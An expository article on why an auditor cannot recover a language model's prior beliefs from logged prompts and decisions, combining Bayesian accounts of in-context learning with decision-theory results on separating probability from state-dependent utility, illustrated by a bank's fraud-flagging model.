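# Inferring a language model's beliefs from logged prompts when its pretraining prior is unknown

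## Prompts, priors and beliefs: the terms of the problem

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Companies use these models to make or recommend decisions, and they can log each input and answer. Inferring a model's beliefs from its log means using that record to estimate the probability the model gave to some fact at the time of a decision.

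Suppose a bank uses a language model to check card payments. The model receives the record of a 2,400-euro payment to an electronics shop abroad, along with a police bulletin, fetched by a search tool, about thieves who use stolen cards at that shop. It outputs one word, "flag". Months later the customer complains, and an auditor wants to know what probability the model assigned to fraud. The auditor has only the payment record, the bulletin and the output, which are consistent with a probability of 90%, or with one of 5% and a low threshold for flagging.

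The *state* is the unknown fact that the right decision depends on, in this case whether the payment is fraudulent. The *prior* is the probability of fraud the model assigns before it reads the logged text. The *signal* is everything in that text, and the *posterior* is the probability of fraud the model assigns after reading it. The *likelihood ratio*, which connects the prior to the posterior, is how many times more probable the signal is if the payment is fraudulent than if it is honest.

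### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it is simplest in odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, so 20% is 1 to 4. Writing *F* for fraud and *s* for the signal:

$$\frac{P(F\mid s)}{P(\text{not }F\mid s)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not }F)}\times\frac{P(s\mid F)}{P(s\mid \text{not }F)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If a model's prior probability of fraud is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and the signal is 20 times more probable with fraud than without it, the posterior odds are 20 to 49, a probability of about 29%. With the same likelihood ratio, a prior of 0.1% gives a posterior of about 2%, and a prior of 20% gives about 83%. The log would look the same in all three cases up to the final word, and the final word might be the same too.

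When evidence arrives in pieces, the posterior after the first piece is the prior for the second, and the likelihood ratios multiply. If a payment record has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a bulletin has a ratio of 5, their combined ratio is 20, provided the two are independent given the state. They may not be independent if a search tool picked the bulletin because it matches the record. The bulletin's ratio must then be calculated conditional on the record.

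To choose an action, a decision-maker needs both the probability of each state and a *utility*, the value it places on an action's result in a given state (a loss is a utility with its sign reversed). An action's expected utility is the sum of its utilities across the states, each weighted by that state's probability. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed fraud has a loss of *r*, and the probability of fraud is *p*. Letting the payment through has an expected loss of *pr* and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so flagging is better when *p* exceeds 1/(*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use this relation to write matched prompts, so that a loss ratio of 2 puts the threshold at 33% and a ratio of 9 puts it at 10%. The model that assigns fraud a probability of 29% would therefore pass the payment under the first ratio and flag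 it under the second, so its choice alone does not separate its probability from its utility.

Statisticians and economists say that a kind of data *identifies* a quantity when only one value of the quantity would fit an unlimited amount of such data. If the auditor knew that the posterior odds were 20 to 49 and the likelihood ratio was 20, the only prior odds that fit would be 1 to 49, found by dividing the first by the second. If the auditor knows only the likelihood ratio, every prior probability between 0 and 1 still fits. Another ten thousand log entries of the same kind would not fix this failure of identification, because the problem is not a small sample.

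### What a log holds and what it omits

A fairly complete log contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's prompt, any retrieved text and the output. It omits the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and the training data. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that the weights and training data of many leading systems are unavailable outside the companies that made them, so behaviour is often the only evidence.

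The log also omits two less obvious things, the model's likelihood ratio and its payoffs. The log contains the bulletin's words, but the likelihood ratio depends on how much more often the model would expect such a bulletin to accompany a fraudulent payment than an honest one, which the log doesn't record. Similarly, a system prompt may state the cost of a missed fraud, but the model may act as though the cost were different.

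### How pretraining supplies a prior

A language model acquires its prior fraud rate in pretraining, rather than having developers enter it directly. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "fraudulent" completes a certain kind of passage 3 times in 100, a model that gives it probability *q* has an average penalty of −0.03 log *q* − 0.97 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 0.03. Training thus pushes the model towards the frequencies in its text. These may differ from the frequencies at the bank, since people have more reason to write about a stolen card than about an uneventful purchase.

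Such frequencies affect a model's answers even where they should be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing.

A fuller account came from research on in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, imagined that each training document arises in two steps: nature draws a hidden concept, such as "short biography", and then draws the words according to that concept. A model that wants to predict the next word of a document has to work out which concept it is in. Given a prompt with a few names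 and nationalities, followed by "Marie Curie was", a good predictor infers the pattern and continues with "Polish". Formally, the prediction is an average over concepts:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

The second factor under the integral is a posterior over concepts, which depends on a prior over concepts that comes from pretraining. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) applies the same idea to tasks in general, treating the pretraining distribution as a prior over tasks and the context as evidence about which task is at hand.

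The auditor wants the model's prior over fraud, which is the average of the fraud probabilities under each task, weighted by the model's prior over tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives 90% to the hypothesis that the text is an ordinary bank statement, where fraud has a probability of 0.1%, and 10% to the hypothesis that it is an investigator's case file, where fraud has a probability of 50%. Its overall probability of fraud is then about 5%. If a system prompt that begins "You are a fraud analyst" moves the two hypotheses to even weight, the probability of fraud rises to 25%, although the model has received no new information about the payment. The wording of the instructions is therefore evidence too, and an auditor who counts only the payment record and the bulletin will misjudge the prior.

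How long the prior over tasks keeps its influence depends on the prompt. Xie and colleagues prove that the weight on every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, provided the right concept is distinct enough from the rest. *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the shift from the pretraining distribution towards the task distribution depends on the length of the context and the distance between the two distributions. The prior still has considerable influence on the response to a fraud prompt with one payment and no worked examples.

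### How good the approximation is

Real models approach the theory's ideal to varying degrees. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the Bayesian prediction only in the limit of infinite model capacity and infinite pretraining data. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) bound the shortfall. They split a model's average squared error into a "Bayes gap", the distance between the trained model and the best possible in-context predictor, and a remainder that no model could remove because the task itself is uncertain. The bound on the gap falls with more and longer pretraining prompts. When inputs at the time of use differ from those in pretraining, the gap incurs a penalty proportional to the distance between the two distributions.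 Their theorems cover a simplified network on regression problems, so the direction of these effects is more likely than the rates to hold for a bank's model.

Even a model that approximates Bayes' rule well does not store its prior explicitly in its weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the inference as "amortized", meaning that the model learns a map from context to prediction during training and then applies it without running Bayes' rule over an explicit prior. Researchers can still recover the prior in a toy setting. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) takes a small model trained on sequences of coin tosses with random biases, lets it generate from an empty prompt, and finds that the implied distribution of biases closely matches the one used in training. In that experiment, the researchers knew that the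 hidden quantity was the coin's bias. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies a major challenge for in-context learning in general, which is that researchers neither know nor control the hidden quantity. Even full access to the training text might not reveal the prior, since experiments summarised in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) indicate that the diversity of pretraining tasks determines which prior a network follows.

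Measurements of how closely general-purpose models follow Bayes' theorem are mixed. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models that had only been pretrained, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. They measured the probability of, for example, "Jane Austen" against "William Shakespeare" as the speaker's favourite author, before and after the sentence "I prefer reading social observers". They then compared the change in log odds with the log likelihood ratio that the same model assigned to that sentence. For an exact Bayesian the two are equal, so plotting the change against the ratio gives a slope of 1. In the ten models they tabulate, the slope ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, and the change and the ratio had the same sign in 64% to 76% of comparisons. Larger models mostly did better. If the bank's model had a slope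 of 0.48, a likelihood ratio of 20 would have the effect of a ratio of about 4, and would raise a prior of 2% to 8% instead of 29%. An auditor who assumed exact updating and worked back from 8% would infer a prior of 0.4%, about a fifth of the true value.

Newer models that write out reasoning before they answer come much closer to the correct posterior, at least on well-posed problems. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built worlds of eight fictional protein classes, told each model the prior and the exact probabilities of every experimental result, and compared its answers with the correct posterior. Without reasoning, the models drifted far from it after a few experiments; the better ones often picked the right class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, modern models came close. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on a harder version without a closed-form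 solution until the experimenters let it run code. These results concern updating from a prior stated in the prompt, and don't show what prior a model brings to a payment record when none is stated, or how it turns the prose of a police bulletin into a likelihood ratio.

An older test for Bayesian updating needs no stated prior. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian's present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make later. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, started from the premise that a general-purpose pretrained model can at best approximate Bayesian learning, and built practical checks of this property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that they found modern models violate it in controlled synthetic experiments. Ku and colleagues argue that a Bayesian description is useful even when a system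 only roughly follows it, because the departures then stand out and call for explanation. For the auditor, "the model updates by Bayes' rule" is therefore an assumption to check for the particular model and kind of text.

### The meaning of "belief"

An auditor can define a model's belief in a state modestly, as a probability that helps predict the model's actions. This definition comes from interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder turn this view into a statistical model in which belief is one hidden number between 0 and 1 for each case, and every answer the language model gives is a noisy reading of that number. Because a single real number could in principle encode any behaviour, they also require the probability of an action such as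 flagging to rise steadily with the belief. Whether real language models satisfy these assumptions is an empirical question.

In this sense, a belief is separate from the steps that follow it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the belief, the policy that turns it into probabilities of acting, and the action itself, and notes that several beliefs can lead to one policy and several policies to one action. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how far models defer to their users, studies the probabilities that a model outputs and makes no claim about a hidden state behind them. This usage suits an experiment in which someone asks the model for a number, but nobody asked for one in the bank's case, so it leaves the auditor with nothing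 to infer.

The belief also belongs to a particular run of the model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So if the bank's model reasoned before it wrote "flag" and the log omitted that reasoning, the model may have held different beliefs in two runs with identical entries.

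Philosophers dispute whether a system has a belief just because attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour, and part of the debate is about whether a believer must also have the right kind of internal state. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything. Beliefs in the predictive sense also need not be perfectly coherent, since Yamin and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a decision-maker can hold beliefs that guide its choices but do not fit together as probabilities. The auditor does not need to settle the philosophical dispute to look for the number that best accounts for what the model did with the payment and would do with others like it.

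## Why choices reveal only probability multiplied by utility

Decision theorists tried to infer probabilities from choices long before language models existed. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s all started from betting. If someone would rather bet ten euros on rain than on sunshine, she presumably thinks rain is more probable. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) explains that bets suit this purpose because a bettor tries to profit from the way the world goes without changing it. This makes a bet a minimal kind of action, from which an observer who knows the bettor's basic preferences can infer a belief. De Finetti wrote in 1937 that the conditions on which a person would bet on an event reveal the probability that person gives it.

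The bank's auditor relies on the same idea, since flagging a payment amounts to betting that it is fraudulent and accepting a loss if it isn't. But this method fails even when the chooser is perfectly rational and the observer has a record of every choice the chooser would ever make.

### Savage's uniqueness claim

Savage's theorem of 1954 seemed to make good on the promise. In his framework an *act* is anything that yields a definite payoff in each state. "Flag the payment" is an act, because it has one result if the payment is fraudulent and another if it is honest. The data are a person's preferences between all pairs of acts. Savage listed conditions (axioms) on these preferences and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if she were maximising

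$$V(f)=\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Here *f*(*s*) is the payoff of act *f* in state *s*, *p* is a probability and *u* is a utility that depends on the payoff alone. (Savage's own version needs infinitely many states. The sum belongs to a simpler version with finitely many, which Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, uses.)

According to the theorem, the probability *p* is unique, and the utility *u* is unique up to a positive affine transformation. That is, we can multiply *u* by a positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Many readers took the uniqueness of *p* to mean that a full record of choices fixes the chooser's beliefs.

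Savage proved a narrower result. If two pairs of a utility and a probability both reproduce the choices, and a payoff has the same utility in every state under both pairs, then the two probabilities are equal. The second condition excludes *state-dependent utility*, in which the same payoff is worth more in one state than in another. Without that condition, more than one *p* can reproduce the same choices.

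### The rescaling proof

Take someone whose choices fit Savage's formula with a probability *p* that is above zero in every state. Let *q* be any other probability that is also above zero in every state (theorists say that it has full support). Now multiply the utility of every payoff in state *s* by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*), and call the result *u*ₛ. Then for every act *f*:

$$\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s))=\sum_{s} q(s)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))=\sum_{s} q(s)\,u_s(f(s))$$

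Each act has the same expected utility under the new pair as under the old one, so both pairs predict the same choice between any acts, including choices that nobody has yet offered. Random variation in a language model's answers doesn't distinguish the pairs either. If the frequency of "flag" depends on the expected utilities of flagging and passing, both pairs predict the same frequency.

This also works when the original utility differs between states. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) starts from such a utility and rescales it in the same way. In the bank's case, utility differs between states because a missed fraud can occur only if the payment is fraudulent, and a false alarm only if it is honest. Suppose a model gives fraud a probability of 20% and treats a missed fraud as 9 times as bad as a false alarm. Applying the proof to that model gives the first and last rows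 of this table.

| Probability of fraud | Loss from a missed fraud | Loss from a false alarm | Expected loss if it passes the payment | Expected loss if it flags the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 0.84 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 9 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 2 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

All three models flag the payment by the same margin. In each row, the odds of fraud multiplied by the ratio of the two losses equal 2.25, and the choice depends only on this product. Adding a third option, such as sending the payment to a human reviewer, would not distinguish the models. If review gives the middle model a loss of 0.5 whether or not the payment is fraudulent, rescaling gives the other two models losses that differ between the two states, but the expected loss is 0.5 for all three.

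Tsakas works through a case with money. A man has Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness that has left him paralysed, and an observer wants to know how probable his wife thinks his recovery is. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy with a premium of $10,000 that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Buying it gains her $90,000 if he stays paralysed and costs her $10,000 if he recovers. If each extra dollar is worth γ₁ to her when he recovers and γ₂ when he does not, her indifference implies

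$$\frac{P(\text{paralysed})}{P(\text{recovers})}=\frac{\gamma_1}{9\,\gamma_2}$$

An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers concludes that she gives recovery a probability of 90%. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, the inferred probability is 82%, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50%. Tsakas supposes that she does value money more if her husband is well enough to enjoy it with her. If so, the standard assumption overstates the probability she gives recovery, by an amount that can't be inferred from the policy.

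In an example from Baccelli, a person's choices are compatible with any probability strictly between 0 and 1 for an event *E*. Suppose that, for any payoffs *x* and *y*, she is indifferent between "*x* if *E* happens, *y* if not" and "*y* if *E* happens, *x* if not". If payoffs have the same utility whether or not *E* happens, she must give *E* a probability of 1/2. But she would be just as indifferent with a probability of 1/3 if payoffs had 3/2 of their usual utility when *E* happens and 3/4 of it when *E* does not, because 1/3 × 3/2 and 2/3 × 3/4 both equal 1/2. For any other probability *q*, the factors 1/(2*q*) and 1/(2(1 − *q*)) have the same effect. The probability cannot be 0 or 1, because she would then not care what she received in one of the two cases.

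Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave these factors an everyday meaning in 1990, with an example about two currencies that Baccelli retells. Call the currencies crowns and francs, and suppose that a franc buys one crown if *E* happens and two crowns if it does not. A woman who gives *E* a probability of 1/2, and for whom a crown is always worth the same, is indifferent between winning a crown if *E* happens and winning one if it does not. An observer who takes the crown as the stable unit of value therefore infers a probability of 1/2. But she values a franc won if *E* does not happen twice as much as a franc won if it does, so an observer who takes the franc as the stable unit infers 1/3. Her preferences are the same in both cases, because every bet in francs is also a bet in crowns. An observer cannot tell from them which currency is stable, so the inferred probability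 depends on the observer's choice of unit.

### What the axioms test

Savage knew that the value of a payoff might depend on the state, and two of his axioms rule out some forms of this dependence. The third axiom requires someone who prefers *x* to *y* outright to also prefer *x* to *y* supposing that a given event happens, unless the event is *null*, meaning that she does not care what she would receive if it happened. The fourth requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she would rather bet on.

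Baccelli illustrates what these conditions accomplish with the case of a Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. An observer offers Smith bets on the operation to find out what he believes. Baccelli stipulates Smith's beliefs, then varies how he would value money as a widower.

In one variation, Smith would become cautious if his wife died, so *x* dollars would have a utility of √*x* if she died and *x* if she lived. Suppose he gives her death a probability of 50% and can bet on either her death or an event with a probability of 10% that can happen only if she lives. With $100 at stake, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers to bet on the less probable event. With $9 at stake, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers to bet on her death. This reversal violates the fourth axiom, so the observer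 can see that something is wrong. If Smith is instead an ascetic who would consider money a burden as a widower, he would rather bet on something impossible than on his wife's death. The observer can detect this case too, because that preference violates the third axiom.

Two other versions of Smith satisfy every axiom, yet an observer using Savage's method would still get their beliefs wrong. The first would be downhearted if his wife died and would enjoy each dollar half as much. He gives the operation an even chance of success, but because a dollar is worth twice as much to him if it succeeds, Savage's method assigns success a probability of 2/3. The second would be so devastated by her death that no sum of money could matter to him. He also gives her an even chance of dying, but his indifference to money makes her death a null event, to which Savage's method assigns a probability of zero.

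These cases lead Baccelli to correct the theorem's uniqueness clause. Even when all the axioms hold, we can replace *p* with any other probability that is above zero for every non-null event. If Smith cares what he receives if his wife dies, he must think her death possible. But we can't infer from his bets whether he thinks success more probable than failure.

State-independent *preferences* are different from state-independent *utility*. A person has state-independent preferences if her choices satisfy conditions like Savage's third and fourth axioms, which guarantee that some state-independent utility would reproduce those choices. She has state-independent utility if each payoff really is worth the same to her in every state. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, notes that choices between acts can test whether a state-independent description of a person exists, but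 that testing whether it is the true description requires other data. Tsakas also argues that economists often confuse the two concepts because their names are so similar. The economist Edi Karni calls state-independent utility a convention that the axioms do not imply.

The same gap affects the standard ways of paying people to report their beliefs honestly. A *scoring rule* pays a person according to the probability she reports and what then happens, and its designer sets the payments so that an honest report earns the most on average. Tsakas points out that each possible report is an act, because it brings a different set of payments across the states. Choosing a report is therefore choosing an act from a menu. The downhearted Smith would overstate the probability of success, because money is worth more to him in that state.

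### Ramsey's neutral event

Ramsey's method appears to avoid the difficulty because it begins with an event that has no value to the person in itself, which he called *ethically neutral*. If such an event has a probability of one half, such as a fair coin landing heads, an observer can use bets on it to measure the person's utilities, and then use those utilities to measure every other probability.

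The observer needs a way to recognise such an event. Some of Ramsey's successors identify it by behaviour, as an event on which the person is willing to swap any two prizes. But Baccelli's event *E* fits that description, and it can have any probability between 0 and 1. Ramsey's own definition requires the person to be indifferent between the event and its opposite, other things being equal. This would be enough if the observer could establish that indifference, but choices between acts can't establish it. An act settles what a person receives in each state but not which state occurs, so she never gets to choose between a world in which the coin lands heads and an otherwise identical world in which it lands tails. Baccelli concludes that the assumption of a neutral event draws most of its force from the assumption that utility is state-independent, and that Ramsey is no better placed than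 Savage in this respect.

A coin toss may well be neutral for almost everyone, but the observer assumes this about people rather than learning it from the data. Fraud is clearly not neutral for a model instructed to prevent it.

### Attempts to separate belief from value

The economist Jacques Drèze was working on the problem by 1961. He was interested in people who can influence the event they are betting on, such as an archer who bets that he will miss the target and then misses on purpose, which economists call moral hazard. Drèze saw that a person's efforts to bring an event about also reveal something about her beliefs, and he came to hold that an observer can separate belief from value only when the person has such influence. Smith cannot influence the outcome of his wife's operation, and a model that checks card payments cannot change whether a payment is fraudulent.

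The case of Mr Smith comes from a private letter that the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage ten years later. *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987) appeared in print only when Drèze added the exchange to one of his essays. Savage answered that such cases describe the payoffs wrongly. Smith would receive either "$50 and my wife is alive" or "$50 and my wife is dead", and it isn't odd to value these differently. Once the payoffs include everything Smith cares about, their utility no longer depends on the state.

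The redescription is natural, but it undermines Savage's theorem. His proof needs preferences over all ways of assigning payoffs to states, including the act that yields "$50 and my wife is alive" whatever happens. In the state where Smith's wife dies, that act requires her to be both dead and alive. Nobody can offer Smith such an act, so his choices can't reveal how he ranks it. Baccelli adds that the same redescription would define away every case of state-dependent utility, including the ordinary ones that insurance economists study, such as people who value money differently when they are ill. Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious and that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

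Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a better method in 1983, though it required more than choices. Baccelli explains the approach through a related theorem by Karni and Schmeidler. Real bets show that a dollar if the operation succeeds is worth twice as much to the downhearted Smith as a dollar if it fails. The observer then asks him to rank imaginary lotteries that state the chances of success and failure as well as the sums of money, so his own opinion about the operation doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose he says that, when the stated chances are even, he would need $20 if the operation fails to match $10 if it succeeds. A dollar is then worth half as much to him if he is widowed. Dividing the ratio of 2 from the real bets by the ratio of 2 from the imaginary lotteries gives his actual belief about the operation, which is even odds.

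These rankings are not choices in the ordinary sense. Smith acts on the beliefs he has, but the observer is asking what he would prefer if he had others. Some of the comparisons require him to weigh a prospect under one set of beliefs against a prospect under a conflicting set, which no decision requires. For the devastated Smith, the method shows that his indifference comes from his values and not from a belief that his wife is safe, but it cannot recover the probability. Baccelli accepts these limitations and concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices.

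The statistician Herman Rubin arrived at the same obstacle from an unusual direction in 1987. He was looking for the weakest axioms of rational behaviour he could find, in the hope that they would permit a consistent alternative to Bayesian methods. Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, recounts that the attempt failed, because even these axioms imply that a rational person maximises a weighted sum of the utilities she would have in each state:

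$$U(\cdot)=\sum_i w_i\,U_i(\cdot)$$

The weights *w*ᵢ need not be probabilities, though. Within a single state, multiplying all utilities by a positive number *a*ᵢ changes no choice, so the scale of each state's utility is arbitrary. Even if the person has a prior probability *p*ᵢ for state *i*, the weight in the sum is *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, and her behaviour determines only this product. Rubin compared this to a group decision, because going from one known state to several possible ones is formally the same as going from one person to several, and economists have no general way to tell whether one person's gain in utility is larger than another's. This did not alarm him, since a person can behave coherently, and remain Bayesian, without separating her utility from her prior.

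### Whether the separation matters

Rubin's attitude is common among theorists. If two pairs of probability and utility lead to the same choices, an observer who wants to predict choices can use either. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, attributes this view to early decision theorists and replies that people want to know beliefs for other reasons. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices does not care whether the expert will buy a house. Baccelli gives the example of a political expert who believes a candidate will win but would find the victory so disastrous that she would not care about money afterwards. Someone who forecast the election from her bets would conclude that the candidate had no chance.

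Even for prediction, knowing only the product of probability and utility is sometimes not enough. Suppose the bank tells the three models in the table, which all flag the payment, that 5% of payments like this one are fraudulent, and each adopts that figure as its probability. The first model already believed this, so it still flags the payment. The other two now pass it, because their loss ratios of 9 and 0.25 mean they flag only above 10% and 80% respectively. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the models' earlier choices, which were identical. An observer who knows the product can predict behaviour after a change if they also know the factor by which the probability and the utility each changed. They can't work out that factor when one of the two moves to a new value from an unknown starting point.

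A more radical response is to stop looking for the belief behind the bets. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, argues that betting rates for money are the only probabilities we can measure, even though they combine what a person believes with how much she values money in each state. Economists call these rates *risk-neutral probabilities*, because they are the beliefs that would explain the bets of someone who valued every dollar equally. The wife's risk-neutral probability of her husband's recovery is 90%, whatever the values of γ₁ and γ₂. Nau holds that such rates are good enough for statistical inference and decision analysis, and that any "true" probability behind them has to be a primitive notion, known only from what people report about themselves.

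*Bayesianism without priors, acts without consequences* (Nau, 2005) shows that a person can also update risk-neutral probabilities by Bayes' rule without anyone identifying her true prior, provided that she does not care about the evidence for its own sake and cannot influence it. If the wife learns of a test result that is three times as probable for patients who stay paralysed as for those who recover, her betting odds on recovery fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. Her actual odds also fall to a third of what they were, but the bets don't reveal where they started. Someone trading with her needs only the betting odds, but the auditor has to say whether the bank's model assigned a probability of more than 50% to an honest customer being a thief, and that requires the actual starting odds as well.

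### Choosers who depart from expected utility

The rescaling proof assumes that the chooser maximises expected utility with a single probability. Nau and others held that the difficulty of separating probability from utility would arise for any kind of belief, and Baccelli wrote much the same in 2015. In his later paper, he argues that some other kinds of chooser are less affected by it.

His main example is a person who has a set of probabilities in place of one, and who judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. Theorists call this rule *maxmin expected utility* and often use it for people who dislike vague odds. Suppose such a person thinks that the probability of fraud is somewhere between 20% and 40%. She evaluates an act that turns out badly in case of fraud as if the probability were 40%, and one that turns out badly for honest payments as if it were 20%. A rival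 description of her must work for both kinds of act. Say that it multiplies her utilities by *a* if the payment is fraudulent and by *b* if it is honest. To leave her choices unchanged it has to divide her probabilities by the same factors, and the results must still add up to 1:

$$\frac{0.2}{a}+\frac{0.8}{b}=1,\qquad \frac{0.4}{a}+\frac{0.6}{b}=1$$

The only solution is *a* = *b* = 1, so there is no rival. An ordinary maximiser with a probability of 20% has to satisfy only the first equation, which has infinitely many solutions, including the *a* = 2/9 and *b* = 8 used in the last row of the table. Baccelli proves more generally that if the set contains as many linearly independent probabilities as there are states, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, then no state-dependent utility can reproduce the choices.

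The argument depends on the assumption that the factors *a* and *b* are the same for every act, which choices cannot confirm. If the value of a payoff could depend on both the state and the act, the original problem would return for each act separately. Baccelli accepts this limitation and notes that Drèze's solution through moral hazard needs the same assumption. Later results are mixed. Tsakas cites two papers in which beliefs can be recovered in some cases outside expected utility, and another, by Karni, in which the problem persists.

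Even where the method works, it may not recover a belief. A person who acts as if fraud had a probability of 20% to 40% may be unsure of the odds, or may have a fairly definite opinion and a strong dislike of uncertainty. A set of probabilities inferred from choices tends to combine uncertainty about the odds with dislike of uncertainty. To use Baccelli's result on the bank's model, an auditor would first have to show that its decisions depart from expected utility in the required pattern, which takes many decisions under varied payoffs. If the model consistently maximised expected utility, its choices between acts would be compatible with any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

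## What logging the prompt and retrieved documents adds

The choosers in the last section acted on one fixed opinion. A log of a language model's decisions also records what the model read before each one. One payment arrives with a police bulletin and another with a flight booking that explains why the customer is abroad, so the model's probability of fraud rises and falls while its payoffs presumably stay the same. An auditor still can't separate belief from payoff by observing how the decisions respond, even if the auditor knows exactly how strong each piece of evidence is.

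### The rescaling proof with recorded signals

Write *ℓ*(*x* | *s*) for the probability of receiving signal *x* in state *s*. After reading *x*, a model with prior *p* gives state *s* a posterior of *p*(*s*)*ℓ*(*x* | *s*) divided by the overall probability of *x*. That divisor is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action is best. The model therefore chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

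$$\sum_s p(s)\,\ell(x\mid s)\,u(a,s)$$

Let *q* be any other prior that is above zero in every state. As in the proof without signals, multiply the utilities in each state by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*):

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\ell(x\mid s)\,u(a,s)=\sum_s q(s)\,\ell(x\mid s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(a,s)\right]$$

The likelihoods are the same on both sides, so knowing them does not exclude *q*. The factor *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) does not depend on *x*, so the same rescaled utilities reproduce the model's choice after any document, whether it is already in the log or received later.

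### A model that starts flagging at a likelihood ratio of 4

Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed fraud (the inverse of the loss ratio *r* used earlier). The model flags a payment when its posterior odds of fraud exceed *c*. Since posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the *switch point*, the likelihood ratio at which the model changes from passing to flagging, is

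$$L^{*}=\frac{c}{\text{prior odds}}$$

Suppose the auditor knows the likelihood ratio of everything the bank's model read, and finds that the model passed every payment with a ratio below 4 and flagged every one with a ratio above 4. At least three models fit this log.

| Prior probability of fraud | Cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed fraud | Probability above which it flags | Posterior at a likelihood ratio of 2 | Posterior at a likelihood ratio of 8 |
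|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4/19 | 17% | 10% (passes) | 30% (flags) |
| 20% | 1 | 50% | 33% (passes) | 67% (flags) |
| 50% | 4 | 80% | 67% (passes) | 89% (flags) |

The prior odds in the three rows are 1/19, 1/4 and 1. Multiplying each by 4 gives the cost ratio in the same row, so all three models switch from passing to flagging at a document ratio of 4 and act alike on every payment. But their beliefs about fraud differ, and those beliefs are what the auditor was asked to find out. When the model flagged the customer after reading a document with a ratio of 8, it believed fraud was more likely than not if its prior was 20% or 50%, but not if its prior was 5%. A posterior of 67% leads to a flag in the middle row but a pass in the bottom row.

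The log still helps the auditor because it links two unknown numbers, the prior odds and the cost ratio, so that either one determines the other. Anyone who claims that the model had a prior of 5% must also claim that it treated a missed fraud as almost five times as bad as a false alarm, and the auditor can judge whether that is plausible.

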